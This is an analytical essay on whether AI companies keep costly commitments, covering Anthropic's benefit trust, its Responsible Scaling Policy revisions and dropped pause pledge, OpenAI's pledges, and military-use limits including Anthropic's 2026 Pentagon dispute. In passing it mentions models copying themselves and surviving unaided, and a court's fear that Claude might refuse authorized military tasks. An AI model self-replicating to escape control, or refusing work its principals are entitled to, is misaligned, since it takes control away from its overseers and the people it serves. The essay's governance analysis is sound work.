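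The prospectus describes the trust more cautiously than the 2023 description, which said that it "is an independent body". The cover of the 2026 filing says that it is "intended to operate as" one and that it "generally" has the authority to elect most of the directors. Such qualifications are normal in a securities filing, and "generally" may well refer to the designated seat. The cover does not mention that stockholders might be able to end the trust, but it refers readers to a section on the risks of the governance structure.

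The filing is much blunter about public shareholders, warning that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of stockholder votes or board elections. The cover's description of the trustees is less accurate. It refers to expertise in AI safety, which was evident among the trust's first members but is harder to find among the four who held office when Anthropic filed.

Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic plays down in the filing both the dangers of AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, so that it can claim a great mission while sounding like a normal company. If he is right, Anthropic emphasizes restraint to the public and profit to investors, as a signaling company would. Lawyers' caution could also explain this difference, because promising in a prospectus to sacrifice profits for safety is risky if nobody knows how large the sacrifice will be.

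### How much the trust reveals about its founders

The trust has never visibly bound Anthropic, so we can mostly only guess how much the company gave up by having it. It does not seem to have made raising money difficult. In the offering, investors paid $83 a share even though they could not elect a majority of the board, and the stock closed at $88.91 on its second day of trading. OpenAI, by contrast, had told California's attorney general that its nonprofit's control drove many investors away. Perhaps buyers of Anthropic's stock trusted the founders to keep the trust in check, or perhaps they expected the trustees never to do anything expensive. Either way, keeping the trust through the offering was not much of a sacrifice.

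Setting up the arrangement in 2021 is better evidence that the founders meant to bind the company. Anthropic was new and unknown to most of the public, and it did not publicize the plan in detail for another two years. The arrangement could still have impressed the first investors and recruits, some of whom cared deeply about AI safety. Founders who wanted to bind their company were perhaps twice as likely to write such a committee into their early investment documents as founders who wanted only to be trusted.

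The November 2025 increase in the thresholds also counts in the founders' favor, because the company had committed to it in advance and it made the trust harder to remove as Anthropic became more valuable. OpenAI's reported changes to its profit cap instead loosened the constraint. The slow appointments count slightly against Anthropic. In the studies of executive pay plans, boards that meant to use a plan did so at once, whereas Anthropic and its trustees took eight months longer than planned to appoint the first director. Keeping the trust agreement private for more than three years is worse, because publishing it would have done the company little harm if the terms were as strong as the publicity implied.

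Class F is the hardest evidence to interpret, because it suits both founders who distrust investors and founders who simply want to stay in charge. Founders who feared their own future judgment should have been more reluctant to choose it. They could have given the trust a fifth seat, or left its fourth one free of conditions, and still kept public shareholders from taking over. The choice suggests that by 2026 the founders worried more that others would give in to temptation than that they would themselves.

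This evidence makes sincerity only slightly more likely, and that conclusion is firmer for the constraint on investors than for the one on the founders. The trustees have not yet come into public conflict with the founders or the shareholders, and at both Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI, the guardians' formal powers proved much weaker in such a conflict than they had looked beforehand.

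## Pledges to pause development at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's trustees restrain the company mainly through the directors they elect. In theory, a published promise to stop work when a stated danger appears can restrain it without a boardroom dispute, and Anthropic made such a promise in September 2023. Keeping that promise could have set the company back far more than the trust ever has, because a developer that stops training for months while its rivals continue may never catch up. OpenAI has made three related promises since 2018. As far as outsiders know, neither company has stopped work because one of these promises required it.

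### What Anthropic promised in 2023

The promise was the core of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which deals with catastrophic risks from its models. It set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the safety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Anthropic put its models at the time at ASL-2. ASL-3 covered models that could substantially help someone cause a catastrophe, for instance with a biological weapon, or that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves and survive unaided. Anthropic had to secure such a model against theft before training it, and could release it only if expert testers failed to get dangerous help from it.

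In bold type, Anthropic (2023) drew the consequence. It would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them outran its ability to follow the safety procedures. The pause was supposed to work like this:

1. Anthropic tests a model for dangerous abilities whenever the effective computing power behind it has grown fourfold, and also every three months.
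2. If a test gives a warning and the next level's security measures are not ready, Anthropic stops training and studies the risk.
3. If the test turns out to have been too cautious, Anthropic writes better tests and updates the policy before it resumes.
4. If the danger is real, training stays stopped until Anthropic has defined the next level and put its security measures in place.

Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. It expected the ASL-3 requirements to be "difficult, binding constraints" that might become relevant within a year or two.

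The one exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic might then loosen its restrictions substantially if AI could help in the defense, but only in consultation with governments. It expected most ordinary revisions to be incremental. If other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, Anthropic wrote in a footnote, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to".

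### Loosening before 2026

Version 2 allowed much of that excuse. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection, and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own models would then add little to the danger. Williams and Freund, comparing the two texts in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, show that a careless competitor was now enough to trigger an exception that in 2023 had required something like a rogue state. The clause is in a footnote to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), along with a promise to acknowledge the overall risk and to press the United States government to regulate.

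Anthropic made several other changes before it dropped the pause commitment.

| Date | What Anthropic loosened | How near a pause was |
|---|---|---|
| 15 October 2024 (version 2.0) | Wider exception for careless rivals; signs of autonomy lead to more testing instead of automatic ASL-3 safeguards | Distant: Anthropic first applied ASL-3 seven months later |
| 31 March 2025 (version 2.1) | No deadline for defining the next level's tests | Less than two months before ASL-3 |
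| 14 May 2025 (version 2.2) | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | Eight days before the first ASL-3 model |
| 24 February 2026 (version 3.0) | No general commitment to pause | None due, but Anthropic could foresee one |

In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its own conduct and admitted some small lapses, such as finishing a round of tests three days late. It then lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, saying that rushing made the tests worse.

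Despite its technical wording, the March 2025 change was important because it removed a reason to pause. In 2023 Anthropic had promised to define the warning signs for ASL-4 before it trained an ASL-3 model, so leaving ASL-4 undefined would itself have been grounds for pausing. Anthropic now promised only to reconsider its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. In the same version, it did name two higher thresholds, one for helping a state's weapons program and one for dramatically speeding up AI research, but it left most of the ASL-4 safeguards for later.

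The May 2025 revision changed which insiders ASL-3 security had to stop from stealing a model. It had previously covered all employees except highly sophisticated ones working for a hostile state, but now excluded all sophisticated insiders. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 safeguards. Without ASL-3 security, the company would have had to stop training anything as capable, and either find equally strong temporary measures or delete the model. The old rule would therefore have applied within days, but nobody outside Anthropic knows whether the company would have failed to meet it.

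In the change log of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic explains that people who want help with a weapon are more likely to trick a released model than to obtain a stolen one, and that few employees could steal one anyway. This is sensible, but it was equally true in March, when Anthropic revised the policy and left the insider rule unchanged.

### The rewrite of February 2026

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy came out during the same weeks as the company's dispute with the US military. It divided the old policy into measures Anthropic would take regardless of what its rivals did and recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic said it could not commit to following alone. Most of the demanding safeguards for future models became recommendations.

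The main argument for the change was that the danger to the world depends on what every leading developer does. If a careful developer stops and the others don't, the least careful set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research at the frontier. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone".

A second argument was that the thresholds discouraged honesty. Reaching one would trigger very costly safeguards or a pause, so Anthropic had a motive not to declare that a model had done so, and the public might then get too reassuring a picture. It was also harder than the company had expected to tell whether a model had reached a threshold. Anthropic (2026) gives biology as an example. The company's models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but those tests could not show that the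 risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available before such studies ended.

The argument about rivals would be more convincing if it were new. It was already foreseeable in 2023 that competitors might not stop, and Anthropic had expressly refused to treat the risks they posed as an excuse. Anthropic had also hoped that governments would act by the time it reached the thresholds with expensive requirements, and they had done little. That is a real change in circumstances, but a pause might itself have prompted governments to act. Williams and Freund point out that it would have been a credible sign that Anthropic thought the risks were serious.

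The argument about motives applies to the new policy too. Anthropic still promises to delay development if it has or is about to have a highly capable model, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. Anthropic itself judges whether both conditions are met, so it now has a motive to think that its rivals are close.

Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic had decided that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not meet the next threshold for automated AI research, which was the ability to fully replace an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Anthropic (2026) admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and was more subjective than it would like. Crossing the threshold would not have forced a pause by itself. Anthropic already had the required security, but it would also have had to write a convincing case that it had controlled the risk of models pursuing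 the wrong goals.

The thresholds after that were harder to meet. The old policy required that a model that dramatically accelerated AI research have at least enough security to stop state-backed thieves. Anthropic illustrated how hard such measures could be by citing RAND, an American research institute, which considers its highest security standard, SL5, currently impossible to meet. Williams and Freund equate the ASL-4 standard with RAND's less demanding SL4, so the example somewhat overstates how difficult the next step was. Still, a company that expected its models to keep improving quickly could foresee that it might have to pause.

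Anthropic could also have waited and used its 2024 exception for careless rivals. It wrote in version 3.0 that a race of the kind it feared had "not yet arisen" but looked likely. This means it rewrote the rule before the conditions for the exception existed.

### What replaced the pause, and what stayed

The new policy contains several new duties:

- Every three to six months Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its released models and on any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks. It has to explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risks.
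- A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists public goals, which Anthropic says are not hard commitments, and Anthropic grades its own progress.
- If the argument that rivals pose similar risks plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report.
- An outside expert must review the report if it covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has cut out important information.
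- If a competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it.

The third of these gives the trustees a new, direct veto over one kind of decision. The veto is weaker than it looks, because management decides how much a decision depends on the comparison with rivals, and the board needs only to consult the trustees before amending the policy. In April 2026 Anthropic also gave the trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers.

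Anthropic kept the ASL-3 protections, the officer responsible for the policy, the anonymous channel for reporting violations and the yearly outside check on procedure. It has promised to delay when it is clearly ahead. It will also delay if all its relevant competitors have strong safeguards that it has not yet matched. In April it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit. That freedom had never been in doubt and creates no obligation to pause.

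Fixed thresholds are harder to replace. Chris Painter of METR, an organization that tests AI models, worried that without them the danger might rise slowly, with no single moment setting off an alarm.

### The charge of a broken promise

The case against Anthropic rests less on the policy's text than on how its staff had talked about it. Mowshowitz collects the evidence in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, said that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy "binds them to a mast", as Ulysses had his crew do to him. When a critic complained that it was unclear when the company would pause, Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger quoted the bold sentence and said the critic had evidently not read the policy. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's response to the British government, called the pause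 commitment "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI governance, accused Anthropic and its staff of using the commitment to dismiss critics, to recruit people who cared about safety, and to argue for voluntary promises when governments were more willing to consider binding rules. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, agreed that the policy had played some role in recruiting, though a smaller one than talk of not pushing the frontier of AI capabilities. He also said that the early text and many employees' statements had shown poor judgment by making the commitments look much more ironclad than they were. He disagreed about regulation because he thought voluntary commitments had been meant to make similar laws easier to pass. Hubinger defended himself by saying that he had described where the lines were and had not said they would never move.

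Kaplan denied that the company was making any kind of U-turn, and the policy had always allowed amendments. But in 2023 Anthropic had told readers to expect mostly incremental changes, with a substantial loosening only in an emergency, so a reader who relied on that statement would not have expected version 3.0.

Thomas recalled that Anthropic staff were discussing something like the new approach as early as January 2025. Two months later, the introduction to version 2.1 still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Outsiders were relying on a promise that was less certain to last than they knew, though this does not prove deceit, since a company may discuss a change long before deciding on it.

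Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause when it could see that keeping it would require sacrifices, but before it had to make them. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic broke its promises, but he thanks it for saying so in advance, which he considers much better than quietly changing the policy just before a release.

Williams and Freund, who work at the research organization GovAI but wrote in a personal capacity, also disliked the rewrite at first. They worried mainly that dropping the pause made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They became more favorable after studying it. They had already thought a pause unlikely, and the 2024 exception had made the commitment conditional. In their view, Anthropic could pause and fall behind, keep the promise and use the exception, or drop the promise openly and offer more transparency. They preferred the last option, and valued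 the Risk Reports because no other leading developer explained in a structured way why it was going ahead.

Anthropic could also have kept the commitment and required the trustees' consent to waive it. This would have let it avoid a useless pause without leaving the decision to management. Williams and Freund suggest that it could have promised minimum spending on its safety goals, and note that it will mostly be assessing its own work. Their approval of the new policy doesn't show that the old one was sincere, because a policy can be an improvement even if the company used the previous one mainly to win trust.

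### The training delay of November 2026

In September 2026, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI developers had to slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up. By 30 November, Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. Anthropic wanted to use the delay to improve the model's security and its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company was moving more than 100 technical employees from frontier work to projects such as alignment.

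Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making AI more capable. The purpose is to slow the loop in which AI models help build better ones.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the six-week pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, about 5 to 7 percent of its length. The effect is small because the rest of the company's research continues in the meantime. Lifland (2026), who reports this estimate in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks it is slightly too low.

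The 14-day wait would have a larger effect if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of fastest progress, postponing the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and of nearly all office work by about four. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the same group's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is limited because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, wrote that the offer left him nearly speechless. Lifland was more positive, calling the wait "non-negligible" and useful practice.

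A delay can set Anthropic back without making the world much safer. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei called six weeks very substantial, because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors don't seem to have minded. *AI* (Parekh, 2026) relays a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares were up about 8 percent in early trading on the news, at $98.85. If management expected this reaction, the sacrifice was smaller than it looked. Anthropic also had reason to impress investors and legislators, since the announcement came ten days after the share offering closed, in an essay that also asked legislators to adopt five principles for regulating AI.

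In Fearon's terms, the delay is a sunk cost, while the old policy tied Anthropic's hands. The delay is better evidence that the present leaders will give something up now. Mowshowitz had written in April that he saw more hope in a stand a company takes today than in one it promises to take later. A standing rule is meant to show how the company will behave at moments it did not choose, including under other leaders. Anthropic chose the delay's date, its length and the standard for resuming. Nobody could have demanded the delay, and a successor could decline to repeat it without amending anything. The delay is not self-binding, because it limits nothing once training begins.

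Mowshowitz also promised in April to admit he had been wrong if Anthropic paused for an extended period and gave up something important to do so. A six-week pause in one training run, while other research continued, probably doesn't meet that condition.

The 14-day wait is more like a rule, because it covers every new frontier model. But Anthropic can end the experiment at any time, and 14 days is far less than the 60 to 90 that Amodei wants the law to require. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) also contains a kind of new pause pledge. He wrote, in a passage quoted by Lifland, that if Anthropic stopped believing AI could be built safely, "we would stop". The pledge sets no threshold, and only Anthropic can say whether it still believes this.

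### OpenAI's three pledges

OpenAI published its Charter in April 2018, when it was still a nonprofit without investors. OpenAI feared that a race in the late stages of AGI development would leave no time for safety, so it pledged to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. It would settle the details case by case, but described a typical trigger as a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

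Keeping this promise would be a huge sacrifice for OpenAI today, but the company gave up almost nothing by making it in 2018. OpenAI also decides for itself whether a rival is value-aligned and how close it has come, so it can keep competing without breaking its word. Its directors discussed a merger with Anthropic in November 2023, the nearest it has come to joining a rival, but they were responding to the crisis over Sam Altman's dismissal. OpenAI is still competing, and is not known to have treated any other developer as meeting the condition.

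The second pledge was much more definite. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike to work out how people could control AI far more capable than themselves. It promised to devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to this work over four years. Leike resigned in May 2024 and wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI dissolved the team the same month. Fortune then reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests and had never come close to giving it 20 percent.

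OpenAI's pledge did not say how much of the computing power the team would get each year, so a slow start was not strictly a breach. The four years run until July 2027, but the team no longer exists, and OpenAI is not known to have published figures showing that other safety researchers received the computing power.

Keeping the promise should also have become easier with time, because the amount was fixed in 2023. If OpenAI's computing power had tripled every year since then, a hypothetical but reasonable rate, the promised amount would have been less than 1 percent of the total by mid-2026. In the first year, however, the company was short of chips, and it could not use the ones it gave to safety research for products.

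The third pledge is OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, issued in December 2023, three months after Anthropic's counterpart policy. OpenAI promised not to develop a model further if the risk remained critical after safeguards. In April 2025, OpenAI revised the framework to say that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall danger, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

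Anthropic had adopted a similar clause six months earlier. OpenAI's is narrower in one respect, because it applies only after a rival has released the system, while Anthropic could act when a rival was about to cross a threshold. OpenAI is not known to have used its clause. In July 2025, when it first treated a product as highly capable in biology, it applied the stricter safeguards. The clause requires a public acknowledgment, so a secret adjustment would break the policy.

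According to Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), OpenAI also wanted to pace development that year. Favoring an industry-wide slowdown is a smaller sacrifice than promising to slow down alone, and such a slowdown would also restrain OpenAI's competitors.

### The pledges on the four tests

None of these pledges gave an outsider a veto over changes to it.

| Pledge | Who could change or end it | Status in December 2026 |
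|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's commitment to pause | The board, after consulting the trust | Dropped in February 2026, apart from delays in two situations |
| Anthropic's delay and 14-day wait | Anthropic alone | Delay runs into January; the wait is an experiment |
| OpenAI's promise to assist a safer rival | OpenAI alone | No known use |
| OpenAI's computing pledge | OpenAI's management | Reportedly unmet; team dissolved in 2024 |
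| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and its clause on rivals | OpenAI, though a committee of its Foundation can halt a release | No known use of the clause |

Anthropic made a moderate sacrifice under its policy. It expected ASL-3 security to occupy roughly 5 to 10 percent of its employees, put the safeguards in place when a model required them, and later described the burden as reasonable. It never had to make the larger sacrifice of pausing development.

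The timing of the loosening counts against Anthropic. The changes of March and May 2025 came just before ASL-3 applied, and Anthropic dropped its pause commitment as the next demanding level approached. Some revisions added duties, including the threshold for state weapons programs and the trust's new powers, so the company was not only learning that its rules were too strict. The policy was weak on amendment rights from the start. When the board approved version 3.0, the trust's appointees did not yet hold a majority of its seats. The publicity was worse than the text, because employees presented the policy as binding even though the board could undo it.

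Anthropic was perhaps twice as likely to rewrite its pause commitment if it had used the commitment mainly as a signal as if it had meant it sincerely. The evidence for signaling would be stronger if Anthropic had waited until a finished model was at stake, or had lowered its existing safeguards. The delay of November 2026 is evidence of sincerity, but it is weaker, because the criticism that spring had given even a signaling company a reason to make a visible sacrifice. However sincere the founders were in 2023, they did not design the commitment to survive when a pause would hurt the company, since the people who stood to lose from a pause could vote to remove it.

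OpenAI's computing pledge is the most informative of its three. It promised a definite amount of computing power, which management could have begun providing at once, just as boards in the 1980s could have begun using their executive pay plans. By all accounts, OpenAI largely failed to provide it. Sutskever, who might have pressed for the chips as a director, lost his board seat four months after the announcement. The public learned of a shortfall but never of a decision to drop the pledge, and nobody outside management could enforce it. A signaling company was about twice as likely as a sincere one to behave this way. The ratio would be higher if the pledge were worded more clearly and the reports did not rest on unnamed sources.

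The Charter's promise is very little evidence of OpenAI's motives, because OpenAI has never had to admit that it applied. OpenAI's clause on rivals lets it relax its thresholds if a competitor has been reckless, and including that clause is more candid than making a promise it would quietly ignore. The agreement with California also provides some protection that Anthropic's policy lacks, because the Foundation's safety committee can still refuse to release a model if OpenAI uses the clause. However, the boards of the Foundation and the company overlap heavily.

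## Limits on military use at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic

Limits on military work are a better test of whether AI developers will keep a commitment that hurts them than the pledges to pause, which never forced Anthropic or OpenAI to stop. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each restricted what armed forces could do with their AI, and each later dealt with the same customer, the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Google and OpenAI removed their restrictions without any known ultimatum. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions, but in February 2026 it refused to drop the last two, although the department had threatened it with much more than the loss of a contract.

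### Google's weapons pledge

In 2017 Google began helping the Pentagon analyze drone footage with AI, in a program called Project Maven. Most of Google's employees learned of this only in 2018. More than 3,000 of them signed a letter arguing that the company should not be in the business of war, and about a dozen resigned. Leaked emails showed that managers had hoped the work would grow from $15 million a year to $250 million. In June Google told its staff that it would not renew the contract.

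A week later Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published AI principles for the company. Google pledged not to build weapons or other technologies mainly meant to injure people, or surveillance tools that violated "internationally accepted norms". It said it would keep working with armed forces in other areas, such as cybersecurity and training, and would adapt its approach as it learned.

Google had already decided to leave Maven when it made the pledge, so the lost revenue reflects the staff's power. The pledge may have first constrained Google in October 2018, when the company withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion over ten years. Google said it could not be sure the work would fit its principles, but also that it lacked some of the required certifications. The contract would have averaged at most $1 billion a year, less than 1 percent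 of the revenue of Google's parent company, and many people expected Amazon to win it. By the end of 2022, Google had a share of the successor contract.

In February 2025 Google deleted the commitments on weapons and surveillance. Demis Hassabis, who had spent years asking Google for legal limits on its control of DeepMind, and his colleague James Manyika explained the decision in a post mainly about Google's annual report on responsible AI. They wrote that democracies should lead the global competition in AI, and that companies and governments sharing democratic values should build AI that supports national security. The new principles promise human oversight and respect for international law and human rights, but they allow Google to build lawful weapons, which the old principles forbade.

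Google's reasons had some basis, since Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 had persuaded many people in the technology industry that democracies needed better weapons. But a pledge not to build weapons matters most when governments badly want them, and a company could foresee in 2018 that they might. Google had also become less dependent on its staff's approval. It gave in to employee protests in 2018, but in 2024 it dismissed about 50 employees after protests against its cloud contract with the Israeli government. In July 2025, five months after deleting the pledge, it won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million.

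### OpenAI's military ban

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policies, the rules its customers must follow, prohibited "military and warfare" uses as well as weapons development. OpenAI then published a new version that kept the ban on developing weapons but dropped the one on military use, and said it had revised the rules to make them clearer. The Intercept, a news site, noticed the omission two days later. OpenAI said the military ban had seemed to exclude work it approved of, such as cybersecurity tools for the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA.

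A ban that stops an army hospital from drafting letters is probably too broad, but OpenAI could have made an exception for harmless work. The ban also does not seem to have restricted the company much, since it had joined a DARPA cybersecurity contest the previous August, while the ban was still in force.

After that, OpenAI moved closer to combat work. In December 2024 it agreed to work with the weapons maker Anduril on defenses against drones. In June 2025 it won its own Pentagon contract for up to $200 million, which covered "warfighting" as well as office work. Its most important agreement, reached on the night of 27 February 2026, hours after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, let the Pentagon use OpenAI's models on classified networks for all lawful purposes. OpenAI also announced three limits: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no automated high-stakes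 decisions about people. The weapons clause applied where law or Pentagon policy already required human control. Sam Altman soon admitted that the hurried deal looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and OpenAI and the Pentagon added wording against deliberate surveillance of Americans.

### The demand on Anthropic

Anthropic was never opposed to military work. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) said Anthropic was the first developer of advanced models to put them on the government's classified networks. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of what followed. In July 2025 the Department of War awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. By January 2026 Anthropic's rules for defense customers allowed them to use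 its Claude models to analyze foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations. The rules had always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

In the fall of 2025, the department wanted Claude for GenAI.mil, its AI platform for staff. It told Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without human control, and that existing law was not written with AI surveillance in mind. An agency that may lawfully collect scattered facts about people can use AI to combine them on a scale that lawmakers never considered.

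Pete Hegseth, the department's head, met Anthropic's leaders on 24 February. He called their concerns "understandable" but said other suppliers had never raised them, and gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would label it a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from the department, everyone who worked with the department, and all other agencies. Congress had created that label in 2010 for adversaries who might sabotage military systems. Hegseth also mentioned a law that might let him compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that Claude was dangerous.

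Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Hegseth called its stand "corporate virtue-signaling". On 3 March he signed a narrower designation, which excluded Anthropic from contracts involving national security systems. On the morning of 4 March the official negotiating with Amodei still wrote that the two sides were "very close".

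Anthropic wanted the business, too. In an interview on the day of the president's order, transcribed by The Singju Post, Amodei said the company had sought a deal from the beginning. The limits therefore bound Anthropic, because it would have signed if it had not set them.

### What the refusal cost

The agreement that Anthropic put at risk was worth at most $100 million a year, less than 1 percent of the company's annualized revenue, which Particle News puts at roughly $14 billion in February. That is about the same proportion as the contract Google declined to bid for in 2018.

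The penalties Hegseth threatened were much larger. Anthropic told the District Court that the full restrictions would eliminate 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defense contractors and similar customers, and reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". A loss of $3 billion, for example, would have been over a fifth of the February figure. Hegseth's announcement, if taken literally, could have done even more damage, because Amazon and Google, which supply much of Anthropic's computing power, are military contractors. Anthropic knew of the threat for two days before it refused, and as far as it knew, it could have avoided the penalties by agreeing. Few sacrifices by AI developers meet both conditions.

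Much of the threatened loss did not occur. On 26 March the court suspended the measures, although the department remained free to choose other suppliers. By then one partner with a multimillion-dollar contract had replaced Claude in its work for the Food and Drug Administration, and more than a hundred business customers had expressed concern. The department canceled its contracts with Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In June the department announced that it had moved at least two thirds of its AI workflows to other models, Fortune (2026) reported.

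The October prospectus does not show how much money Anthropic lost. *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (Business Standard, 2026) quotes its central warning that the company "may experience material revenue losses or business disruptions". *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic also warned that customers might delay purchases, cancel them or ask for extra contractual protection, and that its reputation could suffer however the lawsuits ended. These warnings are evidence that the danger was real in October, but not that the losses were large. Mowshowitz gives third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, to which the lost agreement would have added about $25 million, or 0.15 percent.

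The prospectus also mentions export restrictions in June, which led Anthropic to disable its two most advanced models for all customers until the government relented. There is no public proof that officials imposed the restrictions partly because of the dispute, but if they did, Anthropic lost far more than the contract by refusing.

Anthropic also gained from the refusal. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store the day after the president's order, and the company reported record sign-ups. Its annualized revenue reached $47 billion by about the start of June. Most of this growth probably had other causes, such as demand for Claude's help with programming. But if the refusal accounted for even a tenth of the increase, it added $3.3 billion a year, roughly what Anthropic had feared losing.

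In February, however, Anthropic could reasonably expect praise and some new subscribers, but hardly enough to cover a loss of billions. It also described the threat to its business differently to different audiences. *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) told customers that the "vast majority" of them were unaffected. Four days later, the company went to court to stop what it called crippling damage. Both statements can be true, since the signed designation was narrower than Hegseth's announcement, but a careful reader would discount each a little.

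### The two court cases

The department based its designation of Anthropic on two laws, so the company had to sue in two courts. In August the District Court in California ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticizing it, and that the designation under one of the laws was arbitrary. In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. The majority held that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse authorized military tasks (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The department may therefore continue to remove Claude and bar its use in defense work. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November.

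The judges also disagreed about why the department acted against Anthropic, which bears on the company's motives. The California court concluded that the department had reacted to Anthropic's public criticism and not to its position in the negotiations. In that case, a quiet refusal might have lost Anthropic only the contract. The appeals judges had already described the refusal itself as the reason for the designation, in an April order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). On that view, a quiet refusal would have had the same consequences as a public one.

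Anthropic first refused in private. Amodei and the department's negotiator were exchanging emails from early December, and the press began to cover the dispute in January. A company that wanted only publicity could have refused in public, though it might also have expected the story to leak.

The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which backed the government in the appeals court, makes a serious argument about who should set limits on military use. It contends that a company can decline military business but should not embed itself in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". That may be right as a democratic principle, and the department could have acted on it by buying from another company, as Amodei had offered to help it do. But the argument does not bear on whether Anthropic meant what it said, because a company can sincerely hold to a limit it had no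 right to impose.

### Why only Anthropic refused

Dependence on government sales does not explain the difference between the companies. Direct military contracts were a tiny part of revenue at all three. Anthropic had the most indirect exposure, because it was far smaller than Google and relied on military contractors for its computing. If exposure had decided the matter, Anthropic should have been the first to give way. But it had some bargaining power, because Claude was already running on classified systems and the government gave itself six months to replace it. Anthropic's leaders may have expected Hegseth to back down.

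Staff pressure explains Google's pledge better than a desire among its managers to bind themselves. It may also have helped Anthropic's leaders refuse the Pentagon. Researchers who had joined because of the company's stance on safety might have left if it gave in, so even leaders who cared only about keeping their staff would have had to weigh that risk against the Pentagon's threats. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a legal brief supporting Anthropic, but a brief puts much less pressure on a company than a wave of resignations, and both employers went on selling to the Pentagon.

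Publicity probably mattered more. Google and OpenAI chose when to remove their limits and drew little public attention beforehand. By late February 2026, newspapers were following Anthropic's negotiations daily, and giving in to an ultimatum would have badly damaged a company that markets itself as more careful than its rivals. Google might also have refused if it had kept its pledge until an official threatened it on television. This cannot be tested, which is the main weakness of the comparison.

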